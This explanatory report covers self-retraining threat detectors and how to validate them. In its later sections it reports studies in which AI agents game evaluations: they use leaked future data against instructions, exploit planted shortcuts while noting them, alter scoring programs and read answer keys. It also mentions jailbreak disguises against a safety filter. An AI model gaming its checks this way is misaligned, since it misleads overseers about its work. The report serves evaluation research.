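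AI2 shows an analyst a fixed number of cases each day, because an unusual user is not necessarily an attacker. Half are the cases scored as most unusual. The other half are the cases that a second model, trained on the analyst's earlier answers, rates as most likely to be attacks. After the analyst labels them all, the system retrains both kinds of model and uses the new versions the next day. Because half the cases are chosen only for being unusual, the system has a chance of finding attacks unlike any the analyst has labelled before.

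The researchers tested AI2 in a simulation on three months of a real platform's logs, with 318 reported attacks that they could link to individual users. With no labels at the start and an analyst reviewing 100 cases a day, AI2 caught 143 attacks, while a search only for unusual users caught 42. A version that started with four weeks of labels caught 211. When the analyst could review 200 cases a day, the share of attacks caught rose from 13% in the first week to 86.8% in the twelfth.

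The 86.8% comes from the last week alone, in which AI2 caught 33 of 38 attacks. An analyst would have gone through 1,400 cases that week to find those 33. Over the whole period, the weekly figures add up to 190 of 318 attacks caught, or 60%.

With 200 cases a day, AI2 wrongly flagged 4.4% of legitimate users, which implies about 4,400 users a day, but the platform had hundreds of thousands. Veeramachaneni and colleagues do not explain the difference. If they tested AI2 on a sample, it would probably catch a smaller share of attacks on the full platform for the same amount of analyst time. They acknowledge that some attacks are never reported. Those attacks count as legitimate activity in the data, so recall here means the share of reported attacks that AI2 caught.

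PatternEx turned the idea into a product. *Shooting the moving target* (Arun and Arnaldo, 2019) describes a platform with 70 models, weekly updates and more than 1,000 deployments at over 30 sites. When a user contributes a new example of an attack, the platform retrains the model and puts it in a central store, where customers' systems fetch it. Users can also suggest new inputs, but not new learning methods, because they are experts on attacks rather than machine learning. The paper's figures show that weekly updating is practical at that scale, but it reports no precision or recall, so they don't show that updating catches more attacks.

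### Google: artificial attacks, then real tickets

AI2's second model wasn't useful until it had labels. Google's detector avoids that wait by starting with artificial data. In *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security*, Momeni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain the method using the example of a reverse shell, a command that makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and gives the attacker control.

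A security analyst describes this attack to Simula, a tool built on a language model. Simula draws up a tree of variants and writes example commands for each branch, and a language model checks whether every example is plausible. In about 20 minutes, it produced 10,000 malicious commands and 10,000 harmless ones. An expert spent several days collecting 70 malicious and 3,500 harmless commands by hand.

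To compare the two sets, the researchers used a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The login model from the earlier example, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 75%, has an F1 of 0.60. A reverse-shell model scored 0.95 when trained on Simula's data and 0.88 when trained on the expert's data. The test cases for these two scores came from a year of investigated tickets, so recall here is the share of already investigated attacks that the model caught.

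In use, the system first filters logs with loose text-matching rules, which for reverse shells reduce up to 250 billion entries a day to about 70,000. The model scores these and passes on about five. After removing duplicates, the system sends analysts an average of 0.48 tickets a day.

The software then adds the analysts' verdicts to the training data and retrains the model every day. A verdict gradually loses weight and drops out after 180 days, so that the model keeps up with changes in Google's network. The software also sets a new cutoff after each retraining, aiming for the average number of tickets that people chose at the start. This keeps the workload steady but ties the number of alarms to analysts' time rather than to the number of attacks. If attacks became much more common, a later cutoff could rise and cause the system to miss more of them.

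Momeni and colleagues ran a fixed model and one retrained daily on a year of commands from Google's logs to see whether retraining helped. The retrained model had already been learning from verdicts for 180 days.

| | Fixed model | Model retrained daily |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found | 43 | 53 |
| False alarms | 107 | 30 |
| Precision | 29% | 64% |

This is good evidence that retraining helps, at least against this kind of attack. The retrained model found every attack that the fixed one did and ten more, so the fixed model's recall was at most 43 out of 53, or 81%. We can't calculate a similar limit for the retrained model, because the table leaves out attacks that both models missed or that the text-matching rules discarded.

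Google also tracked precision in live use from September 2023 to May 2025, and it generally improved. Each point on the chart covers a detector's latest 100 tickets. The reverse-shell detector produces 0.48 tickets a day, so collecting 100 takes about seven months, and a bad update might take months to show up clearly. Momeni and colleagues describe no approval step between retraining and use. After the initial set-up, people only investigate tickets, and their verdicts can give the model wrong labels to learn from. An analyst may escalate a ticket for reasons that have nothing to do with the command, and the command is then labelled as an attack.

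### Sangfor: a filter that rewrites its own training data

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a filter for companies that use language models, for example in customer service. The filter is a small language model that checks what people send and what the main model replies, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Attackers keep finding new ways to disguise harmful requests, such as by writing them in classical Chinese or as a set of equations. Some new kinds of harmful content need no disguise, such as confident but dangerous advice about gas leaks.

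Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the system that has updated this filter since April 2026. They call it SESG, for Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails. Each round begins when the company's security team confirms a new threat. The team collects new disguises from customers, research papers and its own tests. For new kinds of content, software helps by measuring how far each conversation $x$ is from the ten most similar ones in the training data:

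$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'\in \text{NN}_{10}(x)}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\bigr)$$

Here $\phi$ turns a conversation into a list of numbers, $\text{NN}_{10}(x)$ is the set of ten nearest conversations, and the cosine is close to 1 when two lists are similar. A high score therefore means the filter was trained on little that resembles $x$. If at least 30 high-scoring conversations form a cluster, the team decides whether the cluster is a new threat, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise. For a new threat, the team writes a description, defines the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, and attaches at least 30 examples.

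Software does the rest of the round:

1. Three language models write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmful. For a new kind of content, the harmless ones deliberately resemble the harmful ones. The gambling set, for instance, includes a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. This takes about five hours.
2. A second program checks the labels and has the current filter judge every example eight times. It keeps all the examples that the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. This takes about three hours.
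3. A third program trains a new filter on the examples kept from every round so far, which takes about six hours, and then tests it.
4. If F1 on the new threat is at least 0.95, and F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 0.05, the new filter goes into use. If F1 on the new threat is below 0.90, the software writes new examples. In all other cases it gives the filter about eight hours of extra training. After a second failure, the security team takes over.

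A round starts with about two hours of human work and takes 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training. The same job used to take the team 40 to 90 hours by hand. Sangfor faced 15 new threats between April and June 2026, and SESG closed 14 of them. It failed on the other, an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor examples.

The improvements on individual threats are large. For false claims about which country a territory belongs to, F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.99. The test cases for new threats came from real traffic that SESG had not used for training. Scores on six general safety tests changed little over six rounds.

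But a filter can get a high F1 score while wrongly blocking many harmless requests. Before its update, the filter scored 0.84 on role-play requests even though it blocked 67% of the harmless ones. Ming and colleagues also tested the final filter on three sets of attacks from other researchers, and it scored from 0.92 to 0.97. Those sets contain no harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 1. The results on Sangfor's own traffic are more convincing. After the gambling update, the filter caught 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 1.5% of harmless ones. A threat counts as closed when the filter passes a test on something people had already found, so closing 14 out of 15 does not show what share of all threats the filter stops.

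People act at two points in this loop, when they confirm the threat and when they take over after two failures. Ming and colleagues chose to require confirmation, rather than let the software start each round by itself, because it keeps out bad examples and makes it harder for attackers to poison the training data. Their comparison of SESG with AdaptiveGuard, which starts an update when a request looks unusual, suggests another reason. AdaptiveGuard never started an update for the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, because both looked like ordinary text. The researchers also mention a "release review" without explaining it, so there may be a third point at which somebody checks the new filter.

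People also choose what the filter should block. Sangfor's ten categories follow the content rules of the country where it operates, and they include terrorism, pornography, subversion of state power and damage to the nation's reputation. SESG would close gaps in a censorship rule as quickly as gaps in a rule against bomb-making. The filter's mistakes also take effect sooner than those of the other four systems, because it blocks requests directly while the others send alerts or forecasts to people.

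### Microsoft: new alerts from an unchanged model

Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent adapts to each case without retraining. Microsoft's security software groups related alerts into incidents, and the agent looks for parts of an attack that those alerts missed. It runs for tens of thousands of organisations that use the software. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes how it works.

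A language model first chooses which logs to search, and the system builds a timeline of what the users and machines in the incident did. The model then lists possible explanations. For example, a burst of activity might come from a stolen account or from an administrator doing routine work. The agent searches the timeline for evidence for and against each explanation, leaving out the existing alerts because they could bias it towards finding an attack. It then follows up on its findings in a second round. If the agent concludes that the incident's alerts missed something malicious, it writes a new alert with the evidence, a severity rating and advice on what to do. Automatic checks suppress alerts that lack evidence. A typical investigation takes 28 minutes and costs about $2 in model fees.

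The agent generates and tests hypotheses, but it does not build a predictive model. It also does not learn from customers' grades; Freitas and Gharib leave that to future work. Its behaviour can still change when Microsoft switches to another language model. In one of Freitas and Gharib's tests, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 raised the agent's average F1 from 0.65 to 0.78.

Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and marked 871 as right and 217 as wrong, which gives a precision of 80.1%. The grades came from 208 organisations, and no small group of them dominated. The margin of error, 77.6% to 82.3%, accounts only for chance. Customers chose which alerts to grade, so if they were more likely to grade alerts that had helped or annoyed them, the true precision could lie outside that range.

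These grades say nothing about missed attacks. Suppose that the 871 correct alerts were all the attacks the agent caught. Its recall would then be

$$\frac{871}{871+\text{missed attacks}}.$$

Recall would be 90% if the agent missed 100 attacks and 15% if it missed 5,000. Precision would be 80.1% either way, because it is based on customers' grades of the alerts the agent wrote, and missed attacks produce no alerts.

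To estimate recall, Freitas and Gharib took ten complex incidents, removed all the alerts from one phase of each attack, and had Microsoft's experts judge whether the agent recovered the missing activity. With GPT-5.4, the agent had 97% precision and 66% recall, so it missed about a third of the missing activity. Ten incidents is a very small sample, and each still had around ten other alerts for the agent to start from. An attack that triggers no alerts never reaches the agent. The 66% recall is also for a different version from the 80.1% precision, which comes from customers' grades when the agent used GPT-4.1.

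### What agencies disclose

IARPA paid for EMBERS and let its developers publish the results. Few comparable results are public for the systems that intelligence, border and police agencies use now. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the CIA's deputy director said in April that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. AI "coworkers" would help analysts with basic tasks, and people would stay involved. Another CIA official, in MeriTalk's *CIA Enters Scale Phase of AI Adoption*, said that new models sometimes reach the agency's staff within seven to ten days of their release. This shows that the agency can quickly replace a supplier's model, but not that it has a system that retrains itself.

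Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that rules written for searchable databases discourage US intelligence agencies from building their own models and push them towards commercial models that are harder to inspect. If a supplier also controls the updates, the agency may know little about how its system changes.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes a list of its AI uses, the *AI Use Case Inventory*. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 238 uses in the 2025 list, 86 of them for law enforcement. One entry describes a border agency's tool that searches social media for possible threats. According to the entry, an officer reviews the results, and no decision is based solely on the tool's output. The entry does not include who approves changes to the tool's model.

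Such lists also leave out the most sensitive systems. DHS says its own list covers only "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, according to a passage quoted in DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary*. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* (2025) withholds some details because they are sensitive for law enforcement. Agencies can also remove information they have already published. FedScoop reports that DHS removed all the risk-management information for one high-impact tool from its list, although those fields had only ever read "in-progress".

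The disclosures so far do not show whether any agency runs a system that retrains and redeploys itself. Because so much is secret, the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that none exists. More information may become public. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reports that the office of the US intelligence director is drafting common standards, and a bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) has a section on reports about novel uses of AI.

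### Who does what

The published systems often retrain and deploy models on their own, but people still decide what counts as a real threat. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that agents built to defend computer systems often need human approval and are less autonomous than agents built to attack them.

| System | Generating | Testing | Deploying | Changing | What people still do |
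|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBERS | Engineers designed the models | MITRE scored the forecasts | Engineers installed the models; software issued the forecasts | Software learned new keywords; engineers changed the rest | Catalogue real protests and maintain the software |
| AI2 | Researchers chose the inputs and methods; software trained the models | Researchers ran a simulation on past logs | Software used each new model the next day | Software retrained daily | Label a fixed number of cases a day |
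| Google's detector | An analyst planned the artificial data; software wrote it and trained the model | Software set the cutoff; researchers compared versions | Software | Software retrains daily | Investigate tickets |
| Sangfor's SESG | Software writes the data and trains the filter | Software applies a pass mark that people set | Software, possibly after a release review | Software, once people confirm a threat | Confirm threats and take over after two failures |
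| Microsoft's agent | Software writes alerts but builds no model | Customers grade alerts; experts judged ten incidents | Microsoft's engineers | Microsoft switches the language model | Respond to alerts |

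## Can a system be trusted to test its own models?

People designed the test that each new version of Sangfor's filter has to pass. A model-building agent, however, can design its own test. A high score is then weak evidence until somebody else repeats the test on cases the agent could not use. Even an agent that follows every rule can get a good score for a bad model by luck.

### The best of many worthless models

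Suppose a system builds 1,000 models to tell attacks from harmless events, and each of them just flips a coin. The system scores them all on the same 1,000 held-out cases, half of which are attacks. A model gets 500 cases right on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000\times 0.5\times 0.5}\approx 15.8.$$

The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring model should therefore get about 500 + 3.24 × 15.8 ≈ 551 cases right. The system will then report 55% accuracy for a worthless model whose expected accuracy on new cases is 50%.

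The number of test cases matters more than the number of models. With a million coin-flippers instead of 1,000, the best would reach only about 58%. With 100 test cases instead of 1,000, the best of 1,000 coin-flippers would reach about 66%.

Real candidates are rarely worthless, so luck usually does less harm than this. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalyses a large set of AutoML results and finds that the damage is typically mild. But in about 10% of cases, the settings the search selected did worse on new data than the default settings or the first ones tried.

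The damage can be much greater when there is little validation data. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent looked for a way to estimate an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from the model's results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models, and the researchers hid a seventh model's results from it. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent had fitted its method to quirks of the six models, which didn't help it estimate the seventh model's score.

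Trying more candidates can even lead to a worse choice. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a pool of programs, each written by a language model in a single attempt. The researchers picked the program that scored best on a small substitute test, then ran it on the full test. As the pool grew, the chosen program's score on the full test fell, because a larger pool was more likely to include one program that did very well on the substitute test and badly on the full one. A second pool had no such program, and enlarging that pool helped.

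Agents that design their own validation tests are often wrong about which of their programs is best. According to *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), agents' validation scores were only 72.2% accurate as a guide to performance on the real test. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* also reports a gap between the version an agent picked and the best version it produced. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that an agent may validate different versions in different ways, so the scores are not comparable. They tried giving the agent strict rules for validation, but had too few runs to tell whether this helped.

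### Why held-out data wear out

If a system lists all its models before it tests any of them, a statistician can correct for luck, because the number of attempts is known. This correction no longer works when the system uses each score to decide what to build next. Each score reveals a little about the held-out cases, which the system can use to build the next model. After enough rounds, the held-out data in effect become training data.

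*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with random numbers. The experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random inputs and a label chosen by coin flip, so no model could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst kept an input only if it seemed related to the label in both sets, in the same direction and by at least one standard deviation. About 32% of the inputs pass in the training data by chance, and about 16% of those pass again in the held-out data, which leaves roughly 500. The analyst combined 500 inputs into one model, and its accuracy on the held-out data was over 63%.

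Each of these inputs is only slightly lucky, but the luck adds up. Among inputs that pass, the average apparent relationship in the held-out data is about 1.53 standard deviations. With $k$ inputs and $n$ held-out cases, the expected accuracy is about

$$\Phi\left(1.53\sqrt{k/n}\right)=\Phi\left(1.53\sqrt{500/10{,}000}\right)=\Phi(0.34)\approx 63\%,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

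Dwork and colleagues' remedy is the reusable holdout, a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits a model, and the program compares its scores on the two sets:

$$\text{answer}=\begin{cases}\text{training score} & \text{if } |\text{held-out score}-\text{training score}|\le T+\eta\\[2pt] \text{held-out score}+\xi & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$T$ is a tolerance, which the researchers set to 0.04 in their experiment, and $\eta$ and $\xi$ are small random numbers. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on the training data and 0.78 on the held-out data. The program will probably return 0.80, so the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If the held-out score is 0.65 instead, the program returns roughly that number and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering, and the analyst needs new data. In the coin-flip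 experiment, this prevented the overfitting, and the program's reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points.

The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than the experiment used. Dwork and colleagues' formula requires about seven million held-out cases to answer 1,000 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence. The guarantee also assumes that the held-out cases are independent, which is false when people are linked in a network, and that they resemble future cases, which is false when attackers change their methods.

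In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested how quickly model-building agents overfit their validation data. The agents worked on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds and received only a score for each version. Validation scores stayed close to scores on hidden data throughout. The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether a version had beaten the best one so far.

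Such yes-or-no feedback makes it possible to calculate how far luck can go. Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts and sets a new best score seven times. The first attempt always counts as a best score, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways. Each sequence of answers leads to one model, so the seventh winner must be one of at most 14 million models. With $N$ possible models and $n$ validation cases, the gap between measured and true accuracy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

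$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Bertran and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of error, divided equally among the seven winners. With 5,000 validation cases, the limit on the gap for the seventh winner is 4.7 percentage points. With the login company's 2,000 held-out cases, it would be 7.4 points. The gaps the researchers observed were much smaller, at most 1.9 points.

The result changed when the agents could open the validation data. The researchers told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, and for several tasks also used fewer validation cases or added wrong labels. Of 102 saved versions, 38 were overfitted, scoring more than 10% better on the validation data than on hidden data. To see whether an outsider could detect this, the researchers had a second agent rebuild each version from a short description of it and the training data. The rebuilt model fell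 short of the original's validation score for all 38 overfitted versions, and for only 6 of the other 64.

Ordinary reuse of a validation set therefore seems fairly safe if the set is large and the agent receives only scores. The validation sets in the main experiments had 5,000 to 50,000 cases, far more than exist for most rare threats. Rebuilding is a good check for memorised cases, but it would miss a misleading input that is also in the training data, because the second agent would use that input too.

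### An input recorded after the event

Suppose the login company's table has a column for forced password resets. The security team resets a password after it confirms an attack, sometimes days later. In the held-out data, 18 of the 20 attacks have a reset, and so do 10 of the 1,980 harmless logins. A model that flags every login with a reset has a recall of 90% and a precision of 64%, compared with 75% and 50% for the company's original model. But when a new login arrives, the security team hasn't reset the password yet, so the model misses every attack.

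This is leakage. The held-out data contain the same column as the training data, so a larger held-out set would only make the company more confident in a useless model.

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often automated model builders choose such inputs. In its main task, a model has to predict at admission whether a patient will die in hospital. The patients are simulated, and about 8% die. The data include later complications, procedures and the length of the stay, none of which a hospital knows at admission. The researchers matched the strength of these leaks to an earlier analysis of real patients.

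The builders had to maximise AUROC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random survivor. The first builder was a simple optimiser with no language model. It started with no inputs and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the validation data. In all 10 runs it added every leaking input, and on average it added the first at about the third step. The result was the same when the researchers replaced AUROC with AUPRC, which summarises precision across different levels of recall. Leaking inputs predict well in the stored data, so a program that selects inputs by score tends to choose them.

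AUROC also makes the damage hard to notice. In data from 430,731 real admissions to one medical centre, leaks raised AUROC by 0.07 but AUPRC by 0.38. A hospital that looked only at AUROC might see a modest, believable improvement.

Bao and colleagues then tested agents on the simulated patients. In one condition, they asked for the highest AUROC without mentioning when the model would make its predictions. In the other, they told the agents to predict at admission and use no later information.

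| Model | Tested | Leaked, prediction time not given | Leaked, prediction time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | August 2026 | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The agents that leaked in the first condition broke no rule, because they did what the researchers had asked and the request was incomplete. In the second condition, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o did break a rule, although the raw records of those runs no longer exist. Adding a warning that a checker would look for leakage reduced DeepSeek V3's leaks to 5 of 10 and GPT-4o's to none.

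The two newer agents, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra, followed the instruction every time, but with only 10 runs each, the true rate of leakage could still be as high as 31%. In a small test with a different set-up from the others, Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed that the later information would raise its score and then left it out, even when nobody had given it a prediction time. An earlier Claude model had leaked in all four runs of another version of the task.

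Software can catch this kind of leakage if it has a record of when each input became known. Bao and colleagues' checker marks an input 1 if it is available at the prediction time and 0 if it is not. An input that the agent constructs from others gets the lowest mark among its sources:

$$A_{\text{new}}=\min_j A_j$$

A "risk score" that combines age with length of stay therefore gets a 0, and so does any constructed input whose sources the agent does not declare. In a test with 90 submissions, the checker made no mistakes. It still worked after the researchers renamed the columns, while a filter that searched for suspicious names went from catching every leak to catching none. When a program removed the flagged inputs and retrained the simple optimiser's model, the model's AUPRC fell from 0.466 to 0.277, which is a fairer estimate of what it could do at admission.

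The checker accepts what the agent declares without verifying it, so a false account of an input's origin passes. It also misses future information that enters when code processes the whole table at once, for example by scaling every value with an average that includes later patients. The checker also needs someone to supply the times. Bao and colleagues set them for the real hospital data themselves, and independent clinicians have not yet checked them.

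### Planted shortcuts

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, studied shortcuts that come from resemblances between cases. They built three artificial tasks and gave agents a public test set to score against:

- In the first task, the training and test data contained cases from the same sources, as when records from one user appear in both.
- In the second, the test cases were near copies of training cases.
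- In the third, the labels were coin flips, so an honest model could not be expected to beat 50%.

The researchers also kept a hidden test set without the shortcut. An agent that had found a real pattern should do about equally well on both test sets, while one that relied on the shortcut should do much worse on the hidden one.

Seven agents completed 1,258 runs, and two language models judged the results. On average, the judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task it is meant to measure. The rate was 82.5% for shared sources, 72.5% for near copies and 16.3% for coin flips. By agent, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments in many of its runs, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

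The judges also counted ordinary tuning as reward hacking if the finished model depended on the shortcut, so the 57.1% figure includes more than deliberate cheating. But in 59% of the 681 cases that both judges called reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method in its own notes and still submitted the model.

In half of the runs, the researchers added a rule that an improvement did not count if it seemed to depend on leakage, duplicates, overlapping sources or any other shortcut. The agent had to discard such work and report the problem. The rate of reward hacking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of this drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 8.9 percentage points, and the other five agents showed no clear change.

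The rule had more effect on what the agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs, one with the rule and one without, in which the agent took the shortcut both times. With the rule, the share of agents that openly questioned their method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%.

The researchers then asked four of the agents to judge their own work. After each experiment, the agent had to label it valid, invalid or unsure, explain why, and discard it if it was labeled invalid. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate was 56.3% with these labels and 55.6% without them. The samples were small (71 and 63 runs), but there is no sign that self-judgment helped.

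Recomputing the scores on the hidden test set worked much better. In the first two tasks, the typical prediction error was about 1.0 higher on the hidden test than on the public one when the judges had found reward hacking, and about 0.01 higher when they had not. The judges had access to the hidden scores, so this does not prove that their verdicts were right, but it does show that a new test can separate real improvements from false ones if it does not contain the same shortcut. Prasad and colleagues could leave the shortcut out because they had planted it. A company that draws another test set from the same records may copy the shortcut too.

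### Why instructions helped in one study and not the other

In *LeakBench*, two agents obeyed a one-line instruction in every run, while most agents in *BAITBENCH* hardly responded to a longer one. The age of the models may partly explain the difference. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash are newer than the *BAITBENCH* agents, and the oldest models in *LeakBench* often ignored its instruction too.

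The instructions also required different kinds of judgment. An agent that knows the prediction time can check each column and drop those whose values would not exist by then. The rule in *BAITBENCH* mentions duplicates and overlapping sources, but the agent first has to suspect that an improvement came from one of them. A flexible learning method can pick up resemblances between rows even if the agent never chooses a suspicious input.

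A small experiment by Bao and colleagues supports this second explanation. A small language model had built a leaking model. When the researchers told it only that the work had failed the check, it did not fix the problem in any of three runs. When they explained that every input must be available at prediction time, without naming the bad ones, it fixed the problem in all three.

Pressure may also matter. Prasad and colleagues told their agents that the goal was simply to get the best score, that they should keep versions that improved it, and that they should never stop to ask whether to continue. The agents had to balance the validity rule against these instructions. Neither study varied the model, the wording and the pressure separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A precise instruction takes little effort and is worth giving, but *BAITBENCH* is a good reason to check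 the result even when the agent has received one.

### Scoring programs and saved answers

An agent can also change the program that computes its score. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this in *RewardHackingAgents* with tasks on credit risk, image recognition and the sentiment of short texts. They put the scoring program in the folder where the agent worked and asked the agent to improve the score, without suggesting that it alter the test. Agents tried to change the scoring in about half of the runs. None of the agents used the test data for training.

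The changes had no effect on the result when the researchers computed the score with an untouched copy of the program outside the folder. Atinafu and Cohen used two small, old language models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, so the rate of one half is weak evidence about current agents. Their test of the defences is more useful, because it also included a scripted attacker that tried both to alter the scoring and to use the test data. The attacker succeeded every time when the researchers protected only the scoring or only the data, and never when they protected both. In runs with ordinary agents, protecting the scoring added roughly 25–31% to the typical running time.

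Old test results also need to be kept out of the system's reach. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that reviews contracts and improves itself by rewriting its own instructions. In early tests, its agents could access files from previous evaluations that included the expected answers, and the system scored 100% (47 out of 47). In a sealed environment without those files, it scored 68.1% (32 out of 47). The sealed environment also took away the agents' tools, which may account for some of the difference. On each of six sets of tests, the system scored 100% with the answers in reach, and between 35.3% and 88.9% without them.

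A mistake in the answer key exposed the problem. One of the 47 cases required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest review would do that, so a perfect score meant that the agents had seen the key. Wahi now plants impossible cases on purpose and treats a perfect score as a sign that the agents have seen the key. This takes almost no extra work, but it could miss an agent that had found only some of the answers and failed the planted case.

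### What an outside test can miss

A scoring program can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. Wahi also worked on an AI judge that rated computer code from 1 to 5, and had software rewrite the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the whole grading guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the scoring program silently filled in a 3 each time. Those 3s happened to match the experts' ratings better than the working judge's had, lowering the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the software selected the broken version. A person discovered the problem afterwards. Denying the software access to the scoring program would not have helped, because the fault was already in it.

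Wrong labels can do even more damage. A fault in how Wahi's contract system imported human reviewers' decisions caused it to record some bad clauses as acceptable. In one case the system correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, and the test marked this as an error. The software improving the system then deleted the system's tax rules, and the system's score went up. New cases with the same import fault would also have made the deletion look like an improvement.

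The remedies therefore cover different faults, and none of them covers wrong labels:

| Fault | Checking when each input became known | Keeping test data and scoring out of reach | Recomputing the score on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky winner | Does not help | Helps if the builder also gets little feedback | Catches it if there are enough cases |
| An input recorded too late | Catches it if the recorded times and sources are true | Does not help | Catches it if the inputs are as they stood at prediction time |
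| Shared sources or near copies | Does not help | Does not help | Catches it if the new cases are unrelated to the old ones |
| Altered scoring or copied answers | Does not help | Prevents it | Catches it if the new test is also out of reach |
| Wrong labels | Does not help | Does not help | Misses it if the new labels have the same fault |

The best new cases arise after the builder has finished. An independent tester can freeze the model, save each input as it is when the model makes a prediction, and score the predictions once the outcomes are known. The password-reset column would be empty in those saved inputs, and the company would see its recall fall from 90% to zero. Google's live epidemic forecasts were a test of this kind.

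None of these experiments used real threat data. They used random numbers, hospital records, standard machine-learning datasets, contracts and computer code, so their failure rates may not apply to a security team or a border agency. The hospital tests were also easier to score than threat analysis, because a hospital knows which of its patients died. A security team's records list undetected attacks as harmless. If a model found one of these attacks, even an independent tester with new cases would count it as a false alarm.

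## Can a model of a rare threat be validated at all?

New test cases are of little use if hardly any of them are real threats. The login company has 100 attacks in its records, but an agency that looks for terrorists may know of ten cases or none, and it has to find the next one among millions of people.

### One right flag in a thousand

Suppose a border agency screens 100 million travellers a year, 100 of whom are threats. Its model flags 99% of the threats (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless travellers (its false-alarm rate). Each year it therefore flags 99 threats and about 100,000 harmless people.

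Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged traveller is a real threat:

$$P(\text{threat}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}=\frac{0.99\times 0.000001}{0.99\times 0.000001+0.001\times 0.999999}\approx 0.001$$

Here $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate. About one flag in a thousand is right. Better recall would hardly help, because the model already misses only one threat. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

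A second check on the flagged travellers can help a great deal. Suppose it has the same recall and false-alarm rate as the model, and its errors are independent of the model's. A harmless traveller whom the model has flagged is then no more likely than any other harmless traveller to fail the second check. About half of the people who fail both checks will be real threats. But if the second check repeats even 30% of the model's false alarms, most of this benefit disappears:

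| Checks that the traveller fails | Real threats | Harmless travellers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| The model and an independent check | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| The model and a check that repeats 30% of its false alarms | 98 | 30,000 | 0.3% |

Separate checks often make the same errors because they use the same data. If matching software has merged an innocent man's record with a bomb-maker's, the model may flag him, and an officer who looks him up in the same database will find the same mistake.

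A second opinion also loses value when it comes from someone who has seen the first. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied 4,974 yes-or-no forecasting questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of four language models had an error 25% higher than these existing forecasts, but combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones lowered the error by 3.4%, because the models made different mistakes. When the models saw the existing forecast first, the measured benefit of combining fell by about half. Border officers may react differently from language models, but an agency that wants an independent check has good reason to hide the first result from whoever does the check.

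### Ten out of ten

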